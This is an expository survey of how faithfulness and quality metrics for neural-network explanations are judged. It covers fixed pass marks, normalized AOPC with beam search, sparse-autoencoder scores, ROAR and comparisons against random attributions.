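The best-known fixed standard for neuron descriptions is OpenAI's simulation score of 0.8. OpenAI took a score this high to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 descriptions that had met this standard. The researchers used a language model to write sentences containing words that fit each description, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. On average, 64% of the words that fit a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fit its description. One neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

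F1, which combines these two percentages, averaged 0.56, compared with 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired the descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions had passed a fixed mark and scored far above chance, but they were still wrong about much of what the neurons do. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations between inputs to see whether the model's behavior changed accordingly. They found little or no sign that the model used the neurons for the concepts described.

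A high simulation score is compatible with all this because it came from only ten text excerpts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

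The audit doesn't show where the mark should have been set. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, but all 300 descriptions scored above 0.8, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Huang and colleagues would have needed to include descriptions below the mark to show whether it separates better descriptions from worse ones.

Results under a fixed standard depend heavily on where the passing score is set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), the descriptions of latents had an average detection score of 0.72, with a quarter below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Raising the passing score from 0.62 to 0.8 would cut the share of descriptions that pass from three-quarters to one-quarter.

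Software can make unexplained thresholds look official. *Explanation Quality Metrics*, from the documentation for the image-model library autotimm, says an attribution method passes a randomization test if its explanations of the trained network and of a copy with random weights have a correlation below 0.5. A correlation of 0.49 would pass, even though about a quarter of the variance in one explanation could be predicted from the other. The same document grades deletion scores, which average the model's output as the most important pixels are removed, as "excellent" below 0.7 and "poor" above 0.9. It cites the papers that introduced the tests but gives no reason for any of the thresholds.

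Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that a metric have a reliability of at least 0.5, following a 2016 guideline from a journal of chiropractic medicine that treats anything lower as poor. They measure reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. For simulation scores, this correlation was about zero when only the random draw changed. The researchers add that lower values can be acceptable in some applications, and that meeting the threshold doesn't show that a metric measures the right thing.

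Some fixed tests don't even rule out chance. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks whether the numbers in an attribution add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the replacement values. Methods designed to guarantee this sum pass automatically, and so does a random shuffle of the correct numbers. In the first four-input model, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 add up to 1.0 whichever inputs they are assigned to.

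None of these marks comes with an experiment showing that explanations above it serve some purpose and explanations below it don't.

### One number, different models

The main objection to fixed marks is that the same number can mean different things for different models, as AOPC scores do, and better calibration would not solve this. The deletion grades have a similar problem if they apply to raw probabilities. If a model's predicted probability starts at 0.6 and never rises, the explanation will score below 0.7 and count as "excellent", however bad it is.

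Bau and colleagues argue that IoU is comparable across networks, and in one respect they are right, because an overlap of 4% is the same amount of overlap in any network. It isn't equally hard to achieve for every concept, though. A unit counts as active at only 0.5% of locations, so if a concept fills 10% of the area, even a unit that never strays outside it can't score much above 0.05. A concept that fills 20% of the area would be out of reach. (This assumes that the unit is equally active across the images used for scoring, which is only roughly true.)

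One reply is to set a standard for each use instead of a universal one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will always diverge from the model on some inputs. Anyone who demands strict faithfulness can reject every method by finding one of these inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg instead ask for criteria for deciding when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. They suggest judging this separately for each model and task, or for each region of the input space, since a method might be good enough for movie reviews but not for question answering. They offer no numbers and leave the field to develop the criteria.

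Different uses also tolerate different errors. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) compares a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant will act on the factors that an explanation lists, so all of them should be right. The scientist can rule out wrong factors but won't see any that the list omits. A single F1 threshold would treat these two kinds of error alike. At the average rates on the test sentences, someone who used one of the neurons that Huang and colleagues audited to detect the concept in its description would miss about a third of the cases, and half the detections would be false. Whether those error rates are acceptable depends on the use.

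*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that, with current metrics, the right standard can't be found by measuring how well people perform with explanations of varying faithfulness. In three realistic scenarios, faithfulness scores were poor predictors of how much an attribution method helped people. In the two scenarios where attributions helped at all, some of the least useful methods scored among the highest in the field on faithfulness. Usefulness can't stand in for faithfulness either, as Jacovi and Goldberg explain with an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

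Sometimes the decision being explained provides a standard. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's proposed procedure splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 to each of the two factors, so a denial letter limited to two reasons names late payments and inquiries. One purpose of these letters is to help applicants see where they fell short. A lender could therefore require that correcting the named factors would be enough for approval, although the regulation doesn't set this test.

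Correcting late payments and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5, so the letter passes if the applicant is 5 above the approval line and fails if the applicant is 6 above it. In the second case, a letter naming late payments and high credit use would have passed, because correcting those lowers the log-odds by 7. The size of the fall needed varies with the model and the applicant, but every letter must name corrections that would bring the applicant to the approval line. A ranking would miss the difference between the two cases, because four of the six possible pairs of factors lower the log-odds by more than the named pair does, and the letter ranks fifth in both.

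## The case for scaling a score between its floor and its ceiling

Scaled scores make results from different models easier to compare, which addresses the main objection to fixed marks. Finding the true floor and ceiling takes a lot of computation, though, and some popular metrics use a floor so low that almost anything scores well.

### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues scale AOPC with the formula

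NAOPC(f, x, r) = (AOPC(f, x, r) − L) / (U − L)

where L and U are the lowest and highest AOPC of any removal order for the same model f and input x.

In the linear four-input models, the limits differed because one model relied mostly on a single input and the other spread its weight around. Interactions between inputs also move the limits, as Edin and colleagues show with two more small models:

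OR model: 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

AND model: 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

An "or" term equals 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and an "and" term equals 1 only if both are. With all four inputs at 1, both models output 1.0. The OR model's output falls only when both inputs in a pair are removed, so removals take effect late. Its best removal order is x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, with drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 and an AOPC of 0.6. Its worst orders, such as x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂, have an AOPC of 0.325. In the AND model, removing one input sets its pair's term to 0, and AOPC ranges from 0.65 to 0.925. The worst explanation of the AND model (0.65) therefore scores higher than the best explanation of the OR model (0.6).

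Scaling that takes less computation can't correct for this. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) divides comprehensiveness by how far the output falls when the entire text is removed, and adjusts sufficiency in a similar way. This addressed a problem with one of the paper's models, which was trained to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. It predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so an explanation that named no words counted as perfectly sufficient. After scaling, the passages that people had marked in harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text. But removing all four inputs lowers the output of both the OR and AND models by 1.0, so dividing by that fall leaves their scores unchanged.

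The same name can refer to different kinds of scaling, so readers need to check which one a paper uses. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a "normalized AOPC" for SAE latents that divides by the difference between the model's output with all latents and with none. This removes differences in the scale of the output but doesn't involve searching for the best and worst orders.

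### Finding the limits

The exact version of Normalized AOPC scores all N! orders of a text's N input features. Edin and colleagues used it on texts of up to 12 features, which have up to 479 million orders each.

Inputs of this size allow a shortcut. AOPC uses the model's output after each removal, and that output depends on which features are missing, regardless of the order in which they were removed. N features give only 2ᴺ sets of missing features, so one can run the model once for each set, then work out each set's best total from the best totals for the sets with one fewer feature missing. Twelve features need 4,096 runs. A lender with a 20-field form would need about a million, which is manageable for a small model.

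Longer inputs need an approximation. Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up orders one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising ones. To find the upper limit with a beam of size B, it works as follows:

1. Start with an empty order and a running total of zero.
2. Extend each order in the beam by every input feature that it doesn't yet contain. For each extension, run the model with those features masked and add the drop in output to the running total.
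3. Keep the B orders with the highest totals and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the orders contain all N features, then divide the highest total by N.

A second search finds the lower limit by keeping the lowest totals. The two searches together take about B × N² model calls. For a text with 100 input features and B = 5, that is 50,000 calls, against 100 for a raw AOPC score. Edin and colleagues report that the searches took about a minute for such a text on one A100 graphics processor, using BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model. The longest texts BERT accepts, 512 tokens, took about ten minutes each. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and input.

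The search can miss the true limits when the beam is too small. In the OR model with B = 1, removing any single input has no effect, so the first choice is a four-way tie. If the search picks x₃, it next picks x₄, because that lowers the output by 0.3 immediately. It never tries the order that starts with x₁ and x₂, so it reports a ceiling of 0.4 when the true one is 0.6. The best order would get a scaled score of 3.67, which is obviously wrong, but other scores would be inflated without going above 1.

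To guard against this, Edin and colleagues start with B = 1 and double it until the limits stay roughly the same twice in a row. A beam of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets. The fifth, the news dataset AG-News, needed a beam of 1,000, or about 1.4 million model calls for a text of the median length, 37 words. They suspect that AG-News models rely on words that matter only when removed together, as in the OR model, but they haven't tested this.

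### Results on language models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods. The models covered four architectures, and each was trained on one of five datasets. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB movie reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, which makes a score of 0.25 ambiguous. Within each model, the limit also varied between reviews.

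They then compared the rankings from raw AOPC with those from scaled scores. The table gives Kendall's tau, where 1 means that scaling left the ranking unchanged.

| Dataset (longer texts) | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
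| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Scaling mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model, but it often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. A tau of 0.25 means that scaling reversed the order of about three in eight pairs of models. Edin and colleagues list only three models trained on AG-News and three on SNLI, so the figures for models on those datasets come from few comparisons.

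Scaling can't change the ranking of methods on a single input. It subtracts the same number from every explanation's score and divides by the same positive number, which, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, keeps the explanations in order. The small changes in the table come from averaging over inputs. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.10 on an input whose floor and ceiling are 0.5 apart, and loses by 0.05 on an input where they are 0.1 apart. A is ahead by 0.025 on the raw average. After scaling, A wins the first comparison by 0.2 and loses the second by 0.5, so B is ahead. Scaling gives more weight to inputs where the order of removal makes little difference, and it isn't obvious that researchers should want that.

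The changes to model rankings matter more, because researchers often use AOPC to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare raw AOPC across models. Some of these propose training methods or architectures meant to make models more interpretable. If a training method makes a model rely on fewer words, its AOPC can rise even though the explanations are no more accurate. Edin and colleagues didn't repeat the eleven studies, so their results cast doubt on the conclusions but don't overturn them. The same concern applies to pruning, which *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Removing attention layers can move the limits of these scores, so raw scores might change for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

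Scaling matters less for comprehensiveness scores on long texts. Edin and colleagues think this is because most words in a long review have no effect on the output. Once a good explanation has removed the few words that matter, the output has fallen by nearly the full amount at every later step, which pushes both the score and its ceiling towards that value.

Large differences between models remained after scaling. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, got a scaled comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT network and 0.44 for the RoBERTa network, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the methods' assumptions less well. Many methods assume, for example, that input features are independent. This explanation is plausible, but the way AOPC defines the ceiling can also produce a low scaled score.

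### What the ceiling rewards

In both the OR and AND models, the first pair of inputs contributes 0.7 and the second contributes 0.3. The two inputs within a pair are interchangeable, so the natural attribution for both models is 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15. Removing inputs from highest to lowest attribution therefore removes the first pair and then the second.

| | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
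| AOPC of this attribution | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Lowest and highest AOPC | 0.325 and 0.60 | 0.65 and 0.925 |
| Scaled score | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Average scaled score of the 24 orders | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Orders that score lower | 20 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

The attribution loses points on the AND model because removing x₁ switches off the first pair. Removing x₂ next has no further effect, so the highest-scoring orders remove an input from the second pair instead. To reach the ceiling, an attribution would have to rank x₃ or x₄ above x₁ or x₂, even though x₁ and x₂ matter more.

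The result is reversed for sufficiency, which is measured by removing the least important inputs first. The attribution gets a perfect scaled score of 0 on the AND model and an imperfect 0.27 on the OR model. Scaling therefore doesn't settle which of the two measures to use. Shanklin and colleagues think researchers should justify that choice by what the explanation is for.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which inspired the beam search in Normalized AOPC, argues that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency define a good explanation, one might as well use the order that the search finds as the explanation. The search was faster than LIME even with 100 beams, and with one beam it scored better than LIME in less than a tenth of the time. Anyone who would hesitate to send an applicant such an explanation has reason to doubt that a scaled score of 1 means a perfect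 explanation.

The table also shows that you can't tell from a scaled score how an explanation compares with chance. A score of 0.6 is well above the average random order for the OR model and below it for the AND model. In models that only add up contributions, the average random order always scores 0.5, but language models are more complex. Reporting the average random score next to the scaled score would solve this, and scoring a few dozen random orders takes far less compute than searching for the limits.

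### Floors and ceilings for sparse autoencoders

Two common measures of SAE quality are already scaled scores, although their floors are reference points that an SAE can fall below. The first is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (total of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̂ is again the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector x, and x̄ is the average activation vector. An SAE that always outputs the average gets 0, and a perfect reconstruction gets 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, report the fraction on the right, which is the share of variance left unexplained.

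The second measure, loss recovered, tests whether the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The loss here is a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Researchers still use zero output as the floor, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

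Both measures score the SAE as a whole, so neither shows whether the description of a particular latent is right. A high score doesn't even show that the latents are the right ones. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs that explained about 71% of the variance recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could reach the ceiling of perfect reconstruction by giving every activation vector its own latent, which would explain nothing. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, accordingly treats a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient.

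Scores for descriptions of latents can also be scaled, with guessing as the floor. Guessing gets 0.5 on detection and fuzzing, so the scaled score is (score − 0.5) / 0.5. The description of feminine pronouns still has a detection score of 0.90 after scaling, while the vaguer description of people, places and ideas falls from 0.68 to 0.36 on detection and from 0.56 to 0.12 on fuzzing. This formula uses 1 as the ceiling, which may be unreachable if a latent responds to several unrelated things that no short description can cover.

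### How a weak floor inflates a score

Loss recovered is often close to 100%, mainly because deleting a layer's activations increases the loss so much. Conmy and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, used an SAE that raised the loss of GPT-2 XL from 2.88 to 3.06. Replacing the activations with zeros raised it above 10, so loss recovered was about 97.5%. They still didn't think the SAE was particularly good, because most of its latents were never active.

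Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. They considered this figure misleading and looked for a more meaningful comparison. With the SAE in place, GPT-4's loss was about what they would expect from a model trained with 10% as much compute.

The choice of floor can matter a lot. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, disabled components of GPT-2-small by replacing each one's output with zeros, with its average, or with whichever constant did the least damage. None of these replacements carries any information about the input. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and 33.0% as much as the average. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to replacement values that distort the rest of the model's computation, for example because such values never occurred in training.

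Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00. Replacing the output of one such component with an SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to 3.05, and the three constant replacements raise it in roughly the proportions that Li and Janson found. Each of the last three columns shows the loss recovered with a different floor.

| What replaces the component's output | Loss | Floor: zeros | Floor: average | Floor: best constant |
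|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | 3.05 | 94% | 83% | 50% |
| Best constant | 3.10 | 89% | 67% | 0% |
| Average | 3.30 | 67% | 0% | −200% |
| Zeros | 3.90 | 0% | −200% | −800% |

With the usual floor of zeros, the SAE scores 94%. But a constant that doesn't depend on the input scores 89%, so most of the SAE's score reflects how low that floor is. With the best constant as the floor, the SAE recovers only about half of what the component contributes.

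The floors are probably closer together for an SAE that reconstructs everything passing through a layer, as the SAEs of Conmy and Nanda and of Gao and colleagues do. Replacing all of that with a constant leaves the later layers with almost no information about the text, so even the best constant greatly worsens the model's predictions. Loss recovered would then stay high with any of these floors, because they are all very low standards of comparison.

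Scaling also fails when the floor and ceiling are nearly equal. Heap and colleagues point out that the loss recovered metric makes sense only for trained models. A randomized network predicts badly with or without its real activations, so there is hardly any loss to recover.

### A scale with chance at zero

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) designed the SaCo metric in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* so that a random attribution scores zero on average. They sort an image's pixels by attribution and divide them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. Then they replace each group on its own with the image's average value and record how much the model's confidence falls.

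SaCo compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total attribution causes at least as large a fall as the other, the difference between their attributions counts as positive, and otherwise it counts as negative. The score is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values. For example, suppose three groups have total attributions of 6, 3 and 1 and cause falls of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so that pair contributes −3, while the other two pairs contribute +5 and +2. The score is therefore 4/10, or 0.4.

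Scores run from −1 to 1. A random attribution puts each pair in the right order half the time, so its score is zero on average. In tests on three image datasets, random attributions scored close to zero.

A score from a single image is less reliable. When the groups' attributions are evenly spaced, as random ones nearly are, SaCo equals Spearman's rank correlation between the attributions and the falls in confidence. With ten groups, a random attribution's score then has a standard deviation of 1/√9, or 0.33, so about one random attribution in six scores above 0.33 on a given image. A score of 0.3 on one image is therefore only weak evidence of better-than-chance performance, while an average of 0.3 over thousands of images is strong evidence.

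The zero point also depends on removals having different effects. In the OR model, removing any one input leaves the output unchanged, so all pairs are tied. Because SaCo counts ties in the explanation's favor, every attribution gets a perfect score of 1, including one that ranks the inputs backwards. Exact ties are rare in real networks, but the example shows that testing groups one at a time can miss redundant evidence.

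Fixing a score's zero point doesn't determine the rest of its scale. Wu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on ImageNet with different numbers of groups. The top method, Transformer-MM, scored 0.60 with five groups, 0.46 with ten and 0.37 with twenty. ATTCAT rose from sixth place with five groups to second with twenty. If the pass mark were 0.4, three methods would pass with five groups, one with ten and none with twenty.

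### Where to put the pass mark

With a pass mark for scaled scores, every model at least has to reach the same share of its attainable range, but nobody has shown what share is enough. If the pass mark for Normalized AOPC were 0.7, DecompX's average score would pass for BERT and fail for RoBERTa, but no experiment shows that users could rely on the BERT explanations and not the RoBERTa ones.

A scaled score also doesn't show how far apart the floor and ceiling are. For the untrained network that Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested, almost all orders scored within 0.01 of the average, yet the best order would still get a scaled score of 1. If a model's output never changes, the two limits are equal and the formula divides by zero. To avoid being misled, researchers can report L and U with every scaled score and set a minimum difference between them. That minimum would be a fixed standard in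 the metric's own units, which someone would have to justify.

Even a well-defined scaled score may not measure what the user needs to know. Correcting the factors in the credit refusal letter lowers the log-odds of default by 5.5, compared with 4 for the worst pair and 7 for the best. The letter's scaled score is therefore (5.5 − 4) / (7 − 4), or 0.5, whether or not those corrections would be enough for approval.

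## Whether attribution methods beat random attributions

In a 2018 test of attribution methods for image classifiers, several popular methods did worse than picking pixels at random. The result helped make random attributions a standard comparison. Researchers later argued that the test itself partly explained this result, and showed that many faithfulness metrics do not reliably distinguish real attributions from random ones.

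### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to fix a flaw in metrics that remove input features and record the fall in output. A photograph with most of its pixels blanked out looks like nothing in the training data, so a model may fail on it even if the missing pixels carried little information. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), gives a new model the chance to get used to such images:

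1. Run the attribution method on every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution, because the pixels it ranked highest must have carried information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with two controls that don't depend on the model: a random choice of pixels and a Sobel filter, which picks out edges.

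A standard network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, the original network got 0.5% right, but a retrained one got 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore happened because the images were unfamiliar to the network, not because information was lost.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every removal level on all three image datasets. (Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while computing the gradient.) SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did no better. Two related methods easily beat random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging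 them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

Without the random control, nobody would have noticed the failure. At 90% removal, the best and worst of the three basic methods were 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points apart, depending on the dataset, so comparing them only with one another would have ranked one of them best.

Squaring the attributions, without any averaging, raised the basic methods from below random to slightly above it. Squaring moves strongly negative attributions from the bottom of the ranking to the top, which suggests that the negative attributions contributed to the poor results.

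### What negative attributions leave behind

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced the result on three smaller datasets but blamed the test. ROAR assumes that removing the top-ranked pixels of an accurate attribution leaves almost no information about the label. But an attribution describes one trained model, and that model may ignore informative pixels. If two patches of an image carry the same information and the model uses only one, an accurate attribution gives the other a low score, and the retrained model learns from that patch after the first is removed. Hooker and colleagues had acknowledged this problem and tested several levels of removal partly to detect it.

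Signed attributions make the problem worse, because ROAR removes pixels from the most positive attribution down and so leaves the most negative ones in the image. Suppose a photograph shows a kite (the bird), and its wings raise the model's score for "kite" by 1 and for "eagle" by 2. If "eagle" is the only serious alternative, the wings make "kite" less probable and get a negative attribution. But they are still part of the bird, so a retrained model can learn to recognize kites from them.

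Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. One is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their attributions before removing them. In an example with integrated gradients and 90% removal, this brought accuracy to 6% below that of random removal, which reverses ROAR's result. The other is to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so that a good attribution keeps accuracy high even if it misses some informative pixels.

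They also retrain only the network's last layer, which is about 100 times faster and leaves most of the original model intact. Their final measure is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the pixels with the largest attributions and one for removing them. A random attribution should score about zero, because its top pixels are chosen at random whether they are kept or removed.

| Dataset and network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
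|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet, Swin Transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Integrated gradients now clearly beats random on four of the five networks, while plain gradients still clearly beat it only on MNIST. On the Swin Transformer, integrated gradients scores close to random, and Cai and colleagues suspect the cause is the straight path it follows from the reference to the input. For example, with the function (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1) and (0, 0) as the reference, the two inputs stay equal along the path, so the gradient is always zero and both inputs get an attribution of zero. Yet setting either input alone to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the points on the path raised the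 Swin Transformer score to 30.05.

The sign problem is real, and it fits well with Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring helps. The corrected ranking of methods is less certain. Cai and colleagues defend their measure partly by arguing that it ranks integrated gradients first, as theory suggests it should, but the measure is supposed to test that expectation. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, and found that this barely separated the methods.

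### The shape of what is removed

A method can also beat a random-pixel baseline just by removing pixels in clumps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on bird photographs with two random attributions that contain no information about the model. One removes scattered pixels, and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. With 90% of the area removed, the retrained network classified 62% of the images correctly when the pixels were scattered and 5% when they formed a rectangle.

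Song and colleagues blurred real attributions without using the image or the model. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one type of blur and 76 of 81 with another. It improved scores at least as often on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR meant to remove some of its biases. Across attribution methods, the smoothness of the removed region alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in accuracy.

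In the original study, Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. Some of these two methods' large advantage over scattered random pixels may therefore come from the shape of the regions they remove. A comparison with scattered pixels alone can't show how much.

Song and colleagues also show that an attribution can score well on ROAR by describing the data instead of the model. Suppose the input is two random bits and the label is a copy of the first. An attribution that always ranks the first bit higher gets a perfect ROAR score, whichever bit the model uses.

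### Random attributions on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on each of six collections of reviews, then scored explanations of its predictions on that collection and on two others. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency often improved on the unfamiliar text, though the researchers had expected the explanations to get worse.

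The scores of random attributions explain at least some of this. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, had a comprehensiveness of 0.16 on other Yelp reviews and 0.21 and 0.23 on two collections of movie reviews. Random attributions scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19 on the same three collections. DeepLift's lead was 0.04 each time, so its explanations were no further ahead of chance on the movie reviews than on the Yelp reviews. The problem remained even though Chrysostomou and Aletras had already divided the scores by the effect of removing the whole text, as Carton and colleagues do.

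When a model was trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, the random attribution scored 0.27 on comprehensiveness, higher than attention (the weights the model uses to combine information from different words) at 0.22 and DeepLift at 0.25. This case is among the worst of the 18 combinations of training and test data. The table shows how often each method beat the random attribution on comprehensiveness, and by how much on average.

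| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scaled by its gradient | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Input times gradient | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Attention | 15 | 1 | 2 | 0.06 |
| DeepLift | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0.02 |

Most methods beat random attributions here, but usually not by much. DeepLift lost to them seven times, and two of those losses were on text like the model's training data, so unfamiliar text doesn't explain all of them.

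Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend considering a method on unfamiliar text only if it scores above a random attribution, which seems right as a minimum. They also say that a larger lead over random attribution means a more faithful explanation. That is harder to accept, because the size of the lead also depends on how widely scores are spread, as it does with QGE.

### Whether the metrics can tell real from random

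When a method scores worse than a random attribution, either the method or the metric could be at fault. Hooker and colleagues trusted their test and used it to judge the methods. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan and colleagues (2022) instead assumed that real attributions are nearly always more faithful than random ones, and used that assumption to test the metrics.

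They define the diagnosticity of a metric F as

D(F) = P(F scores u as more faithful than v, given that u is more faithful than v)

where u and v are two attributions for the same prediction. To estimate it, they took u from an established method, made v by giving every word a random score, and counted how often the metric favored u. If the random attribution is in fact the more faithful one in at most a share ε of pairs, the estimate is off by less than ε. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two kinds of model.

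| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity (does the probability rise as more important words are added?) | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of attributions with the probability as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% |

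The last figure is low mainly because removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so the metric usually gives both attributions the same score.

These figures are also percentiles, so a diagnosticity of 77% means that real attributions were at about the 77th percentile of random ones on average. A top-5% threshold would probably reject many of them. When one real attribution is compared with one random one, even the best of these metrics fails to score the real one higher about a quarter of the time.

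*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) reports much lower values, averaging 0.39 for comprehensiveness and 0.35 for sufficiency over five methods and four datasets. The random attribution therefore matched or beat the method in most cases. In one medical abstract, the words DeepLift ranked highest contained many repetitions, including a drug's name and common prepositions. The random choice covered a wider range of words, and removing those words had a slightly larger effect (0.853 against 0.813).

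The choice of methods may partly explain the gap between the two studies. Chan and colleagues included LIME and word omission, which measure the effect of removing words, much as comprehensiveness does. Zhao and Aletras used only methods based on gradients, attention or activations. But both studies included integrated gradients, for which Zhao and Aletras found a comprehensiveness figure of only 0.43, so other differences probably matter too.

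Zhao and Aletras suggest a softer form of removal, which blanks out part of each word's internal vector in proportion to the word's attribution. This raised diagnosticity to 0.53 and 0.46, still close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

A method can have a good average score and still lose most individual comparisons if it wins by a lot on some texts and loses narrowly on others. Attention scaled by its gradient, which won all 18 comparisons of averages above, had a diagnosticity of only 0.41 on comprehensiveness in the later study.

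Metrics for image attributions have a similar problem. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three dummies: a random map, a Sobel filter and a fixed blob in the center of the image. None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies near the bottom. Two of these metrics, pixel flipping and a version that removes patches, ranked the random map highly on one type of network. One metric ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

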